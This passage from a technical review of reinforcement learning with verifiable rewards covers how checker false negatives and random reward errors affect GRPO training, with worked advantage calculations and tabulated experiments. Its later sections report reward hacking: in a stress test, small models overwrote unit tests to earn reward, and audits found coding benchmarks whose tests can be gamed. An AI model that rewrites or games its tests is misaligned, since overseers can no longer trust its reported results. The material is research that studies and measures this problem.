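The code also fails to recognise a box that contains curly braces, which LaTeX fractions normally have around the numerator and the denominator. So a policy trained on this code, with 1/2 in the key, would learn to write 1/2 on one line. The prompt in *Guided-RLVR* forbids that habit, though neither notation is mathematically better.

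The pressure could be much stronger outside mathematics. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested math-verify on responses from many language models to several types of question. The checker was 87 per cent accurate on maths questions, but it accepted none of the correct responses to classification questions, where the answer might be the word "positive". This is unsurprising for a maths library, but if a developer used it to train a model on mixed questions, the model would be rewarded on classification questions only for abandoning plain words, if it was rewarded at all.

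Requiring a format can also do more damage than a false negative. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained base models, which have had no training in following instructions, on school and competition maths. They compared two rewards. One gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of format. The other required a strict format, such as a box around the final answer, and gave −1 to any response that broke it.

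Llama-3.1-8B collapsed under the strict reward, as its responses rapidly grew longer without becoming more accurate. Qwen-2.5-7B, which could follow the format from the start, did well at first, but later its accuracy fell and its reasoning became much shorter. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the format penalty discourages exploration, because base models often solve a problem without formatting the answer as required.

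An example shows how severe the penalty for omitting the box is, assuming that a wrong boxed answer still earns 0. Suppose that in a group of eight responses, one has a correct boxed answer, two have wrong boxed answers, and five have no box, though three of those five are correct. The rewards are one 1, two 0s and five −1s, with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The correct boxed answer gets an advantage of +2.12, each wrong boxed answer gets +0.71, and each response without a box gets −0.71, whether or not it is correct.

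The update therefore makes the boxed wrong answers more likely and the unboxed correct ones less likely. An ordinary false negative gives a correct answer the same reward as a wrong one, whereas this penalty gives it a lower reward. That difference may explain why Egashira and colleagues saw mostly delays while Zeng and colleagues saw a collapse, but the models and tasks also differed.

Formatting rules seem to cause less trouble when the model already follows them most of the time. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) describes training with a reward of 1 when the text in the answer tags exactly matched the answer key, and 0 otherwise. With a carefully designed prompt, the base model often used the tags correctly before any training and quickly learned to do so more reliably. The training did not need a separate reward for format.

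### Learning the format or learning the mathematics

If a base model solves a problem but puts the answer where the checker can't find it, the answer scores 0. Training can then raise the model's score by teaching it where to put the answer, without improving its mathematics. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, the model learned the format quickly early in training, which shows that this happens to some extent, but not how much of the gain in accuracy it explains.

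The usual tests can't distinguish learning mathematics from learning the answer format. Cai and colleagues, for example, used the same prompt and boxed format in training and testing so that their checker could read the answers. This is reasonable practice, but a model that has only learned to use the box will score as if it had learned mathematics.

One partial check is to give the model many attempts at each problem, because it then needs only one correct answer in a form the checker can read. Zeng and colleagues gave Mistral-Small-24B up to 128 attempts at each problem from two mathematics competitions, and the share of problems it solved was 13 to 30 percentage points higher after training. They take this as evidence that training improved the model's reasoning and did not just make its existing good answers more frequent.

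The evidence is fairly strong, but it doesn't rule out format learning on hard problems. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 5 per cent of attempts and writes one in ten of those solutions in a format the checker can read. In 128 attempts, it is almost certain to find a solution, but its chance of producing one the checker can read is 47 per cent. Training on format alone could close that gap.

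Egashira and colleagues' results vary by model. Before training, Qwen got 20.6 per cent of responses right at the standard sampling temperature and 53.3 per cent at a lower temperature, which makes its choice of words less random. With sixteen attempts at the lower temperature, it solved 93.8 per cent of the sums, slightly more than the 91.0 per cent it solved after error-free training. Training therefore mainly made Qwen's existing ability reliable. OLMo went from 81.0 to 96.2 per cent on the same comparison, so it seems to have learned to solve sums it could not solve before. Neither result separates the effect of format from that of ordinary arithmetic mistakes.

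These measurements concern accuracy, and none counts how many forms of answer a policy uses before and after training. Zeng and colleagues tracked response length and habits such as checking one's own work, which show changes in the reasoning but not in the final answer. The closest measure to such a count is Egashira and colleagues' FNR. Their checker rejects exactly one form, so the FNR is the share of correct responses in that form. Its rapid fall in the English run shows the form disappearing.

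A proper count would need a careful definition of a form, because the same answer can be stated in many ways. To train their model-based verifier, Chen and colleagues rewrote the sentence that states the final answer in more than 1,000 ways, varying the wording, the symbols around the answer and the punctuation. The count would also need a comparison run with an error-free checker, because a policy can come to use fewer forms by chance, even when the checker rejects no correct answers.

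### When the change matters to a reader

Much of this reformatting is harmless to the reader, as when a policy writes 3/8 for 0.375, stops using a certain bracket or puts its answer in a box. A uniform format may help, especially if another program has to read the output. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, dropping the bracket lowered each model's score by half a percentage point or less.

A change of language is different because an English speaker who asks for a sum and gets the working in Chinese can read the total but may not be able to follow or check the steps. OLMo's repetitive filler leaves the answer in English but makes it harder to read. Neither problem lowers the oracle reward, so a correct response in Chinese gets the same reward as one in English.

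Milder versions could arise with ordinary checkers. If a checker handles units badly, a policy may learn to answer "3" instead of "3 hours". If it fails to parse words, the policy may stop adding conditions such as "provided x is positive". A checker that accepts rounded decimals but not square roots would train the policy to replace exact answers with approximate ones. These are predictions from the mechanism rather than reported results, but in each case the policy would earn more reward for giving the reader less useful information.

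The damage may also extend beyond the answers the checker reads. Gupta and Joshi's survey lists experiments in which Cai and colleagues added errors to the reward, some of which depended on format. In one case, Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9. The survey groups the format-dependent errors with random ones, so it is unclear how much of the fall the format-dependent errors caused.

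## When every correct answer to a problem is rejected

If one worker can finish a job in 12 days and another in 14, together they take exactly 84/13 days. The answer key for this problem has 6.46, and the rule-based Prime Verifier rejected 84/13. Xu and colleagues include the problem among their examples of answers that are hard to check.

A policy training on this problem might write 84/13 in all eight responses. All eight would earn zero, so the policy would learn nothing from the group. When Egashira and colleagues' checker rejected English, a few accepted responses were enough to move the policy to another form. On this problem, the policy has no accepted response to learn from unless it happens to round the answer to two decimal places.

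### Why whole groups fail together

How often a checker rejects every correct response in a group depends on how its errors are spread across problems, as well as on its FNR. If a checker rejected each correct response independently with a probability of 15 per cent, it would reject all of eight correct responses about once in four million groups. A checker that rejected every correct response to 15 per cent of the problems and none to the rest could have the same FNR, but it would reject all the correct responses in 15 per cent of the groups.

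Independent errors do more damage on hard problems, where a group may contain only one correct response. A checker with an FNR of 15 per cent will, on average, reject that response in 15 per cent of such groups. Some verifiers also err more often on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier that works without a reference answer rejected 49 per cent of the correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6 per cent of those to the easiest quarter.

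Real checker errors are partly clustered within groups of responses to the same problem. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, sampled eight responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B to each of 24,998 maths problems and scored them with rule-based checkers. The correlation between errors in the same group was 0.53, where 0 means no clustering and 1 means the checker errs on either all of a group's responses or none. With a correlation of ρ, eight responses are equivalent to 8/(1 + 7ρ) independent ones, or 1.7 here. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units, but 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots.

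Some of this clustering may come from problem difficulty. If the checker errs more on hard problems, its errors will cluster by problem even when they are independent within each one. Xin does not separate this effect from dependence between errors on the same problem. Human annotators labelled only 5,556 of the roughly 200,000 responses, so most of the groups behind the estimate have no human labels.

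The same sample also suggests that few groups are lost this way on ordinary maths problems. Under exact string matching, 67.0 per cent of groups had identical rewards, compared with 64.8 per cent under the most lenient of the four rule-based checkers. Most of these groups probably had identical rewards because the small model always failed the problem or always solved it. But the lenient checker still relies on rules, so it would miss some correct answers that a human reader would accept.

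Xin points out that a group with zero advantages can still change the policy if the training recipe includes a KL penalty. In an all-zero group, nothing counters the penalty's pull towards the starting model.

More training may not help if the checker rejects every correct answer across a whole domain. Gupta and Joshi report that in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, false negatives across an entire domain led to a plateau instead of a delay.

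### How often it happens during training

Xu and colleagues measured the loss in two GRPO training runs, one for each of the base models Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Each run went through 5,000 hard problems from Big-Math-RL-Verified twelve times, in batches of 128 problems with eight responses per problem. Prime Verifier set the rewards. The two language models from their earlier audit of rejected responses then judged the same responses again, but their judgments did not affect the training.

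Early in training, Prime Verifier rejected every response to 50 per cent of the problems, while the model annotators rejected every response to 35 per cent. In a batch of 128 problems, the difference is about 19 that the policy solved at least once but got no reward for. The gap narrowed later in training.

False negatives made up about 20 per cent of all responses on average, which implies a high false negative rate. Even if the checker correctly accepted half of all responses, it would be rejecting 20 of every 70 correct ones, or 29 per cent. That is about twice the rate Huang and colleagues measured for the VERL checker on maths problems.

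The choice of problems probably explains much of the difference. Xu and colleagues picked problems that Llama-3.1-8B rarely solved and on which a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a pass rate of 25 per cent. A capable model can score that low because a problem is hard or because the checker can't read its answers, so choosing problems this way selects for both kinds.

By the end of training, the checker had rejected at least one correct answer on 46.7 per cent of the problems in one run and 50.5 per cent in the other. Xu and colleagues suggest that the policy was exploring answer formats the checker did not recognise. That may be right, but these figures are cumulative and can only rise, so they do not show that the formats became more varied.

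It is more surprising that false negatives stayed common throughout, since a policy should drift towards forms the checker accepts. This may be partly because the policy improved. As more responses become correct, false negatives that make up 20 per cent of all responses are a smaller share of the correct ones. The policy also can't drift towards an accepted form on a problem where it never produces one.

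### Training with the false negatives repaired

To find out how much harm these errors do, Xu and colleagues trained both models again with TinyV, a small language model that re-examines the responses Prime Verifier rejects. They compared this with training on the same 5,000 problems using Prime Verifier alone. A third run used Prime Verifier on 5,000 problems from DeepScaleR, whose answers are mostly plain numbers or other simple expressions.

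The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| Model | Training problems | Checker | HardVerify-Math | MATH-500 | AMC | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hard to check | Prime + TinyV | 68.7 | 73.4 | 43.4 | 32.4 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hard to check | Prime | 58.6 | 72.4 | 44.6 | 31.7 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Easy to check | Prime | 53.0 | 72.6 | 38.6 | 32.5 | 49.2 |
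| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hard to check | Prime + TinyV | 69.1 | 80.8 | 53.0 | 37.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hard to check | Prime | 62.7 | 79.8 | 48.2 | 38.0 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Easy to check | Prime | 55.8 | 78.0 | 56.6 | 36.1 | 56.6 |

Repairing the rewards raised the average by 2.6 points for one model and 2.8 for the other. Most of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that Xu and colleagues assembled because their answers are hard to check. Prime Verifier had rejected at least one correct answer to every problem in the set. On the other three tests, the average gain was 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

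The repaired run also scored slightly lower than the run with Prime Verifier alone on AMC with the first model and on Olympiad with the second. The AMC percentages fit a test of 83 questions, so the loss there would be one question and the other model's 4.8-point gain would be four. The scores have no error bars, and differences of this size could easily be chance.

The gain also depends on the training problems, which Xu and colleagues selected because they trigger false negatives. The checker would make fewer such errors on a typical training set, so repairing them should help less.

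Prime Verifier also scored MATH-500, AMC and Olympiad. Training on its verdicts encourages a policy to use the answer forms it accepts, much more than training with TinyV does. Prime Verifier may therefore have marked some of the TinyV-trained policy's correct answers wrong, so the three tests may understate the benefit of the repair.

A language model scored HardVerify-Math, so the bias there could be in the opposite direction. TinyV learned from language models' verdicts and may share some of the scorer's mistakes. If so, wrong answers that both accept could raise the policy's score. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has reported TinyV's own false positive rate. But a language model can read most forms of an answer, so format alone is unlikely to explain the 10-point gap with Qwen2.5-7B. The policy probably learned to solve more of these problems.

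### A theorem about slower learning

Xu and colleagues also try to prove that false negatives slow training. They define the learnability of step k as

D_k = KL(π_{k−1} ‖ π_k)

where π_k is the policy after k updates. D_k therefore measures how far a single update moves the policy. The theorem states that D_k is larger at every step with exact rewards than with rewards that contain false negatives.

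The proof assumes three things about the probability of success, which is the chance that a response earns a reward. This probability is always higher in the run with exact rewards than in the run with false negatives. In the exact run, it also rises at every step and never doubles in a single step. The theorem as stated omits the last condition, though the proof uses it. A weak policy could violate that condition by improving from 1 to 3 per cent on a hard problem in one step.

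In the argument, D_k is a function of the success probabilities at two consecutive steps. The aim is to show that D_k shrinks as both probabilities fall by the same amount, from their values in the exact run to their values in the other run. This works only if the gap between the runs is the same at both steps. But if the gap never changes, the two runs improve equally fast, which contradicts the idea that false negatives slow learning.

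The proof in the 2025 preprint also wrongly drops two terms with second derivatives a few lines after they appear. The conclusion might still hold under suitable conditions, but the proof does not establish it.

D_k is a KL divergence, which measures the size of an update but not its direction, so a larger D_k is not always better. An update that only replaces decimals with fractions could have a large D_k without improving the policy's mathematics. The training results are better evidence that false negatives slow learning than the theorem is.

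### Problems that never reach the policy

Developers can avoid many false negatives by choosing problems the checker can handle. Xu and colleagues say that training sets and benchmarks often exclude problems whose answers contain ordinary language or complicated expressions. Others rewrite the problems. The DAPO team, for example, changed the problems in its training set so that the answers were integers. If the original answer is 3/8, the new version might ask for the sum of the numerator and denominator, which is 11.

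Rewriting keeps most of the mathematics and removes most of the notation, but it doesn't suit every problem. One question in HardVerify-Math asks which clock is right more often, one that is a minute slow or one that has stopped, and it has no natural integer version. The answer key is a full sentence, and Prime Verifier rejected the answer "stopped".

Filtering by difficulty can remove more problems by accident. A developer may drop problems with a pass rate of zero because the model seems unable to solve them. This also removes any problem for which the checker rejects every correct answer. Xu and colleagues themselves required a pass rate above 5 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B when they chose problems for the repair experiment.

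In their runs with Prime Verifier alone, Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.0 per cent on HardVerify-Math after training on easy-to-check problems and 58.6 per cent after training on hard-to-check ones. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the scores were 55.8 and 62.7 per cent. The hard-to-check problems were more useful for this test even though the checker misjudged many of the answers. Dropping them to avoid false negatives would have led to lower scores on the test than keeping them.

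However, the training sets differed in more than checkability. Half of HardVerify-Math comes from Big-Math, which also supplied the hard-to-check training problems. The pass-rate limits should have kept any problem from appearing in both HardVerify-Math and the hard-to-check training set, but the two may still share subjects and question styles. The hard-to-check problems were also selected for difficulty, while the DeepScaleR problems were a random sample.

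The other tests show no consistent drop in scores. With training on easy-to-check problems, the AMC score was 8.4 points higher for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 6.0 points lower for Qwen2.5-7B. Differences on MATH-500 and Olympiad were below 2 points. This might mean that the model gets worse only at the kinds of problem missing from its training. Most benchmarks also leave out those kinds of problem, so they are poorly suited to detecting the decline.

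### When only an exploit earns a reward

Gupta and Joshi write that false negatives remove learning signal but do not reward wrong behaviour. This is true if the checker makes no other errors, but if the policy can also game the checker, false negatives increase the reward for gaming it relative to solving the problem honestly.

Suppose five of eight responses are correct, two are wrong, and one exploits a flaw in the checker. If the checker accepts the correct responses and the exploit, all six get an advantage of +0.58, and the update doesn't favour the exploit over the correct responses. If it rejects the correct responses and accepts only the exploit, the exploit gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38. The update then reinforces the exploit 4.6 times as strongly and makes the correct responses less likely.

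A maths checker that reads only a boxed answer gives a model few ways to exploit it. Programming tasks offer more, because tests cover only some of a program's behaviour and the model may be able to inspect or change the environment where the tests run.

Tests can also reject correct programs, often because they check for details that the instructions don't mention. A task might require an error message when a file is missing, while the test accepts only one exact wording. A policy given only the instructions has almost no chance of producing that wording, so all eight responses may fail even if each one follows the instructions.

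In 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repair tasks from real software projects. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that the audit found tests that reject correct solutions in at least 59.4 per cent of 138 hard tasks, or about 82 tasks, which is 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. The rate among the other 362 tasks could be much lower, because faulty tests make a task more likely to look hard. A later OpenAI audit estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks in another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, were broken, a term that may also cover other faults.

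The two audits show that the conditions for an all-rejected group are common in programming tasks. However, both concern benchmarks for finished models, and neither trained a policy on the faulty tests, so they don't show how a policy would respond to those conditions.

### New tests that reject the reference solution

Rajan first studied the opposite fault, tests that accept wrong patches (proposed changes to the code). Claude Sonnet 4 looked for patches that passed the tests but behaved differently from the project's own fix (the reference patch), and found them for 22.4 per cent of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them for 57.8 per cent.

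Tests added to block wrong patches can also reject correct ones. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write such tests for eleven tasks and ran each test on the reference patch. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9 per cent) rejected the reference patch. Rajan also examined six faulty tests from another run and found ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong import path and a check that required the opposite of the documented behaviour.

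A test with a wrong import path fails every patch, including the exploit it was meant to block, so the test can look like a successful repair. In a run that didn't check tests against the reference patch, a language model judge approved 24 tests as blocking their exploits, but 14 of them also failed the reference patch. If a developer added such a test to a training environment, every correct patch would earn zero, and the policy could earn a reward only by finding another way around the tests.

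This audit covers a small sample, and Rajan makes no claim about training. The tests came from one fairly old model, and a newer one might make fewer mistakes. Running each new test on the reference patch is also an easy way to catch this fault, although a test that accepts the reference patch can still reject other correct patches.

It is also unclear how often a task both rejects correct answers and can be hacked. The 28 tasks that Claude Sonnet 5.5 could hack in its first run were all among the 32 for which it could produce any passing patch. Across 134 other systems, the average pass rate was 63.5 per cent on the hackable tasks and 25.7 per cent on the rest. Rajan finds that most of this gap reflects how easy the tasks are to pass in general. Honest solutions may therefore pass fairly often on the tasks that are easiest to exploit, which would make this combination of faults rarer than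 the separate error rates suggest.

Training environments contain both faults, at least in different tasks. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a large reinforcement learning run during which the developers merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. Some open environments leaked the answer to the policy, and others were broken. In R2E-Gym, a set of programming tasks, some problems had empty statements. *Avalon-M1* does not separately measure how these tasks affected the policy, so its list is best treated as an audit too. Rajan found two to four hackable tasks among 16 from R2E-Gym.

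ImpossibleBench, which Rajan lists among environments designed to make hacking identifiable, uses tests that conflict with the instructions. No solution that follows the instructions can pass, so any pass is a hack. Because it evaluates finished models, it can show whether a model will exploit such tests, but not whether training on them would teach a model to exploit them.

### Hacking that returns when honest reward is scarce

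In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. A response earned 0.5 points if its code compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. The models could overwrite the test code, though the prompt never suggested it. Wu and Tang describe this access as a deliberate stress test, not a typical setup.

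From the first step, both models tried to rewrite the tests. For about ten steps, most attempts failed because the new tests still contained real checks that the models' programs could not pass. The models then tried to solve the problems legitimately but seldom succeeded. From about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, this time removing the real checks, and this soon became their main behaviour. This happened with both models in all five random seeds.

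Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to hacking because honest solutions earned too little reward. To test this, they first switched to easy and medium problems. Phi-4-mini kept solving these honestly and never went back to hacking, but Llama, which still solved fewer problems, did. They then limited how many correct responses could contribute to each update, trying caps from 50 down to 10. The lower the cap, the sooner both models returned to hacking.

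The cap is the better test because it changes the amount of reward available for honest solutions while keeping the problems the same. It supports the claim that models start hacking sooner when this reward is scarce, at least when an easy exploit is available.

Hacking also seems to have left the models worse at programming. Gupta and Joshi report that Phi-4-mini ended with a hack rate of 99.9 per cent and solved only 1.2 per cent of LeetCode test problems when it could not change the tests. With a training penalty based on the model's internal activity, the hack rate fell to 24.9 per cent and the model solved 12.0 per cent. The difficulty of the problems alone doesn't explain the first result, since the same model could learn to solve more when hacking earned less reward.

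This scarcity came from hard problems or from the cap, not from false negatives. The cap only leaves surplus correct responses out of the update, whereas a false negative causes the update to make a correct response less likely if another response in the group succeeds with an exploit. False negatives might therefore push a policy towards hacking faster than the cap did, but testing this would require a training run in which the checker rejects correct programs and also has a flaw the policy can exploit.

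## What random reward errors do to training

In most experiments on faulty rewards, researchers take an accurate checker and reverse some of its verdicts at random. They then know the error rates exactly, and the errors contain no pattern for the policy to learn. A checker that rejects every decimal does make errors with a pattern, but random errors are easier to analyse because a few lines of algebra give their average effect.

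### Why the learning signal shrinks by J

A correct response earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − FNR, and a wrong response earns it with probability FPR. If r* is the oracle reward (1 for a correct response, 0 for a wrong one), a single formula covers both cases:

expected reward = FPR + J × r*

where J = 1 − FPR − FNR. Cai and colleagues prove this under two assumptions. The error rates must be the same for every problem and response, and the checker's mistakes must be independent of the policy's random choice of words.

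GRPO then subtracts the group mean. The same FPR is in every response's expected reward and in the mean, so it cancels. This leaves J times the amount by which each response's true reward exceeds the true group average.

If a checker has an FNR of 0.3 and an FPR of 0, J is 0.7. In a group of eight responses with five correct, an error-free checker gives a mean reward of 0.625, so correct responses are 0.375 above the mean and wrong ones 0.625 below. With the faulty checker, correct responses earn 0.7 on average and the expected mean falls to 0.4375. Correct responses are then on average 0.2625 above the expected mean and wrong ones 0.4375 below, both 0.7 times the original distance.

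GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors change too. In a large group where a share c of the responses is correct, the checker accepts a share q = FPR + Jc, and the average gap in advantage between correct and wrong responses is J/√(q(1 − q)). With an FNR of 0.3 and an FPR of 0, the gap is 82 per cent of its error-free size when a tenth of the responses are correct, 73 per cent when half are, and 43 per cent when nine tenths are.

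Random false negatives weaken the signal most when the policy is nearly always right. Suppose seven of eight responses are correct. An error-free checker rejects only the wrong response, which gets an advantage of −2.65. A checker with a false negative rate of 0.3 will typically also reject two of the correct responses, and all three rejected responses then get −1.29.

A group of eight correct responses is worse still. It should contribute nothing to training, but this checker accepts all eight only 6 per cent of the time. In nearly every other case, it rewards some and penalises others at random. These updates cancel out on average, but they add noise, and a filter like DAPO's would keep such groups because their rewards are mixed.

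### Learning, drift and collapse

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extend this result from a single update to a whole training run. They treat each problem as a slot machine with several arms, where each arm is a recurring way of answering and some arms are correct. In the simplest version, with one correct and one wrong arm, the probability c of a correct answer changes as

dc/dt = η × (J/σ) × c²(1 − c)²

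where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The product c(1 − c) appears twice for separate reasons. An update needs both correct and wrong responses to compare, and a policy's probabilities are also harder to move when they are already close to 0 or 1.

J is the only quantity on the right that can be zero or negative, so its sign determines whether accuracy rises or falls. If J is above 0, accuracy rises towards 100 per cent. If J is 0, the checker accepts correct and wrong responses equally often, and the policy only drifts randomly because of sampling. If J is below 0, the checker accepts wrong responses more often than correct ones, and accuracy falls towards zero.

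A checker that makes only false negatives has J = 1 − FNR, which can't be negative. Rejecting correct answers at random therefore can't reverse the direction of learning, and learning stops only if the checker rejects every correct answer.

Rad and colleagues describe the effect of errors when J is positive as "rate, not fate", because errors change how fast the policy improves but not where it ends up. They estimate that training at J = 0.5 needs about twice as many steps. That estimate is roughly correct midway through a run, but their equations imply a larger slowdown near the end. After t steps, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/t² with an error-free checker, but in proportion to 1/t with any random false negatives. Cutting the remaining error to a tenth takes a little over three times as many steps with the error-free checker and ten times as many with false negatives. A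 developer with a fixed budget therefore ends up with a less accurate model.

The model also predicts that if 60 per cent of a policy's correct answers are fractions and 40 per cent are decimals, GRPO will gradually turn them all into fractions, even with an error-free checker. Random errors slow this change but don't affect which form replaces the other. By contrast, the cruder training method described earlier preserves the ratio between two equally accepted forms.

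### What a KL penalty changes

Rad and colleagues show that when training penalises distance from the starting model, accuracy settles where the reward and the penalty balance, instead of reaching 0 or 100 per cent. This point is above the starting accuracy if J is positive, equal to it if J is 0, and below it if J is negative.

Since the balance depends on J, random errors now lower final accuracy as well as slowing training. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that the policy still ends up better than the starting model when J is positive, but strictly worse than it would have been with exact rewards, a gap that longer training does not close.

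The size of the gap depends on the strength of the penalty, β. In El Mansouri and colleagues' formula, a policy that starts at 20 per cent accuracy with β = 1 settles at 68 per cent with an error-free checker and at 52 per cent with an FNR of 0.3. With β = 0.1, it ends above 99.99 per cent in both cases. The formula assumes that each round of training finds the best possible policy, which no real run does, so the percentages are only illustrative. They suggest that checker errors should reduce final accuracy very little when the penalty is weak, and that a large loss in such a run probably has another cause.

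### Testing the sign of J

Rad and colleagues tested their predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They used unit tests to get the true verdict on each response, then reversed verdicts at the chosen rates, independently for each response. The model generated eight responses per problem, and training ran for 1,410 steps with no KL penalty. They ran each setting five times. The table gives the share of 594 held-out problems that the model solved on its first attempt.

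| FPR | FNR | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 12.8% |
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The order is as predicted, and training with a checker that rejected 70 per cent of correct programs still produced 40 per cent of the error-free gain. With the same J but only false positives, the model ended at 14.6 per cent. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually catch up, so they support the claim about how fast the model learns more than the claim about where it ends up.

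In theory, a reversed signal as weak as J = −0.1 should move the policy slowly, but accuracy fell almost to zero in the same number of steps that raised it by 3 points at J = 0.3. Rad and colleagues suggest that as the policy got worse, it wrote more responses that exceeded the length limit. The training software gives these a reward of 0 even if the model was on the way to a correct program, which would have pushed J down further.

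At the error rates of ordinary maths checkers, random reward errors lower scores only slightly. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports GRPO runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with deliberately added errors. Averaged over six benchmarks and three random seeds, the score was 48.4 with exact rewards, 48.2 with 5 per cent false negatives and 47.8 with 10 per cent. Theory predicts that this kind of error should only slow learning.

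### Flipping a whole group or one response at a time

Even random errors can occur independently or together, so an error rate does not fully describe them. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) compared the two cases in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, using MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with three tests each. They trained on 374 problems, with the share of tests a program passed as the reward, and measured performance on 90 others using accurate test results.

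In the main experiment, the checker sometimes reversed every test result for every response in a group. Averaged over two late evaluations, Qwen3 8B's reward fell by less than 1 point when up to 20 per cent of groups were reversed, and by about 2 points at 30 per cent. Performance dropped sharply at 40 per cent and above. The uncertainty is larger than the differences at 30 per cent and below. At 20 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the result does not establish that 20 per cent is safe.

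They then kept the error rate at 10 per cent and varied which rewards were reversed together. The table shows the best validation reward in each setting, as a percentage.

| What the checker reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.0 | 90.5 |
| Every result in a group | 89.1 | 90.0 |
| One test, for the whole group | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| All tests of one response | 86.4 | 86.6 |
| Single test results | 85.4 | 87.5 |

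Reversing the rewards for whole groups lowered scores by less than 1 point, while the two kinds of error that affect responses individually lowered them by 3.0 to 4.6 points. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, but the same difference appeared in both models.

The advantage formula explains how this can happen. If the checker turns every reward r in a group into 1 − r, each advantage keeps its size and changes its sign. If this happens to 10 per cent of groups, their reversed advantages cancel part of the signal from the rest, leaving 80 per cent of it on average. If the checker instead reverses the reward for each of eight responses independently at the same rate, all eight rewards are correct in only 43 per cent of groups.

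Independent errors also weaken the average signal more than whole-group reversals do. Suppose the rewards are 1 or 0 and only one response of eight is correct. An error-free checker gives the correct response an advantage of +2.65. With whole-group reversals and a J of 0.8, its average advantage is +2.12. With independent errors and the same J, it is +1.86, because the checker often accepts a wrong response too.

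Two features of this experiment made the reward errors easier to tolerate. The checker's errors were randomized again each time a problem came up, so a problem it misjudged in one pass would usually get the right verdict in the next. The errors also didn't affect the penalty for responses without a proper block of code, so some of the improvement, from about 49 to 90 for Qwen, may have come from learning to finish a response in the right format.

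A small test on science questions weakly supports the same conclusion. Qwen3 8B peaked at 60.0 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, when trained with exact rewards, and at 60.3 per cent when the checker reversed 30 per cent of groups. Plesner and colleagues ran each setting once and used a different training algorithm from the one in the coding experiments.

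### Larger losses under random errors

Other experiments have found both more tolerance of reward errors and much less. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025), as summarised by Gupta and Joshi, reversed the rewards for whole mathematics questions. With 40 per cent of questions reversed, where J is 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 per cent with exact rewards. At 50 per cent, where J is 0, the model did not learn.

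Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on only 30 per cent of questions. J is 0.4 at that error rate, so the theory predicts slow learning instead. The theory may not apply here, because Lv and colleagues trained with proximal policy optimisation, which does not subtract a group mean. The difference between the two models is still a reason not to assume that one model will tolerate the same error rate as another.

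Qwen2.5-7B's starting score of 4.8 per cent is also suspiciously low. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model specialised in mathematics, scored about 52 per cent on the same test before training. If Qwen2.5-7B could already solve many of the problems but seldom gave its answers in a readable form, much of its rise to 72 per cent came from learning to format them, which is easy and could be learned even from very noisy rewards.

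The results of El Mansouri and colleagues vary even more. Independent random errors lowered their models' scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, according to Gupta and Joshi. The runs had a fixed number of epochs (passes through the training problems), so a policy that learned slowly had no time to catch up. A KL penalty also pulled the policy towards the starting model, and the runs lacked the clipping rule that normally limits the size of an update. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the score with noisy rewards by about 6 points. Some of the drop therefore came from the training setup, which made the errors more harmful.

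OLMo3-7B also ended well short when Egashira and colleagues' checker randomly rejected half of all correct answers. The theory predicts only a delay at a J of 0.5, but 500 steps were evidently not enough for the model to catch up.

### Wrong labels taken from the model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied errors in the answer key. They took the supposedly wrong answers mentioned earlier, which Qwen2.5-Math-7B had given to maths problems, and removed those that were correct or doubtful. This left 12,769 problems with a wrong answer as the key. They then trained the same model on these problems with GRPO.

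A model trained entirely on wrong labels scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct labels, 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 points lower on AMC. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box, right or wrong. The damage grew with the share of wrong labels, from about 1.5 points at 10 per cent to 9.8 points at 100 per cent.

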